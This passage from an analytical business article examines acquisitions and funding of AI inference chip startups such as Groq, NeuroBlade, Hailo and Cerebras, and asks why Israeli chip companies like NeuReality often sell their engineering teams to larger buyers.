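Groq made an inference chip and ran its own cloud service. Headlines put the price at $20 billion, but *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that Nvidia's accounts show $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The other $3 billion may be pay for the employees who moved, which accountants treat separately. Nvidia valued Groq's developed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants cannot assign to anything specific. Under US accounting rules, this includes the value of a team that already works together.

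Nvidia did use Groq's chip. *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia was making it in volume, and Groq, which still exists, now plans to install Nvidia's version in its own data centers. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that some of the engineers who built the original chip allege that the board kept billions from other shareholders.

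The two Israeli companies did much worse. **NeuroBlade** built hardware that sped up data analysis by computing inside memory, and had already integrated its product into Amazon's cloud. Calcalist's *After raising $110M, NeuroBlade's engineers join Amazon's Annapurna Labs in quiet exit* reported that dozens of its engineers would join Amazon's Israeli chip division. In Grove Ventures' *NeuroBlade Joins AWS to Drive the Future of Data Processing Innovation*, one of NeuroBlade's investors valued the deal in the tens of millions of dollars. StorageNewsletter (2025) also estimated that the price was less than NeuroBlade had raised.

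Hailo's decline suggests that NeuReality needed more than additional customers. Hailo had over 100 customers and had sold more than 500,000 processors when it laid off half its workforce in June 2026, according to TechTime's *Hailo Lays Off Half Its Workforce* (2026). Investors had put in $344 million, or about $688 per processor sold. Raspberry Pi, which makes computers for hobbyists, launched an add-on kit with a Hailo chip for $70. Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026) reports that Hailo struggled to produce significant revenue and that most of its customers were in East Asia, especially China. Its valuation had passed $1 billion, but Globes' *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* (2026) put the price in the tens of millions of dollars. Peddie expects Microchip to keep Hailo's chips as a separate line, since Microchip is known for selling the same parts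 for decades.

**Cerebras** stayed independent. It raised $1.1 billion in a single round in September 2025, more than ten times the highest estimate of NeuReality's total funding, and its shares now trade on Nasdaq. It sells complete systems and runs a cloud service, so customers can use its chips without attaching them to another company's accelerator. Even so, its new partnership puts its systems next to Nvidia's GPUs and under Nvidia's software.

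Private investors are also still funding smaller companies. Fortune's *Nvidia's Groq bet* (2025) reports that d-Matrix, a US inference chip startup, raised $275 million at a $2 billion valuation, and quotes an analyst who expected the Groq deal to push its next valuation higher. Peddie counts 181 AI processor companies that have raised more than $30 billion in total. The average is about $166 million per company, although a few giant rounds raise it. Of these companies, 25 were acquired, 14 filed to list their shares and two shut down. If those groups do not overlap, about 140 are still private and independent, and many of them presumably face the same choice as NeuReality.

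### What is specific to Israel

Being based in Israel may not be as serious a handicap as the table's figures suggest. Both American companies sold for far more than their investors had put in, while Hailo and NeuroBlade sold for less. But Graphcore, which is British, also sold for less than it had raised, and NeuReality's investors as a group are getting more than they paid. Nvidia bought both American companies, and it has paid well for Israeli companies too. In 2024, it agreed to buy Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among different jobs, for a reported $700 million, about six times what Run:ai had raised.

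Israeli chip companies have also grown large on their own. Mellanox, where two of NeuReality's founders had worked, traded on Nasdaq for 13 years before Nvidia bought it in 2020 for about $7 billion. Israeli chip exits totaled $40 billion over a decade, according to a Calcalist headline relayed by Israel Seen. Mellanox's success later made things harder for NeuReality, because Mellanox's technology became the core of Nvidia's networking business, and Nvidia now sells networking products with its GPUs.

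Investors' preference for software may have contributed to NeuReality's decision to sell. Innovation Israel's *Overview Israeli high tech in 2025* finds that cybersecurity and business software receive 55% of investment in the country's technology companies. Software companies can usually start selling sooner and with less money, so a chip startup has to persuade investors who have quicker options. But Hailo, another Israeli chip company, raised $344 million, so NeuReality's smaller total probably had more to do with its product and lack of sales.

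Distance from customers is a more lasting problem. The companies that spend the most on AI data centers are American, so an Israeli company needs salespeople and often executives in the US long before it has much revenue. Innovation Israel reports that Israeli technology companies have been moving senior management and core research jobs abroad since 2019. It also reports that over 40% more technology workers left the country for long periods in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. British and other European startups are also far from American customers, but they have not had a war at home during those years.

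Israel makes it unusually easy to sell a chip team. Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and Microchip all have development centers there, and a buyer can take on a group of engineers without asking them to move. US startups have also long sold their teams to companies that need their own chips. Abbott and Bizo, in *Amazon's chip deal highlights new exit ramp for silicon startups*, describe Apple's $278 million purchase of P.A. Semi in 2008, which brought it 150 people, and Amazon's purchase of the Israeli company Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $350 million to $375 million. They write that startups sold this way give up on serving a broader market and usually become the buyer's internal design team. Unconventional AI had no Israeli center and will gain one by keeping NeuReality's engineers where they are.
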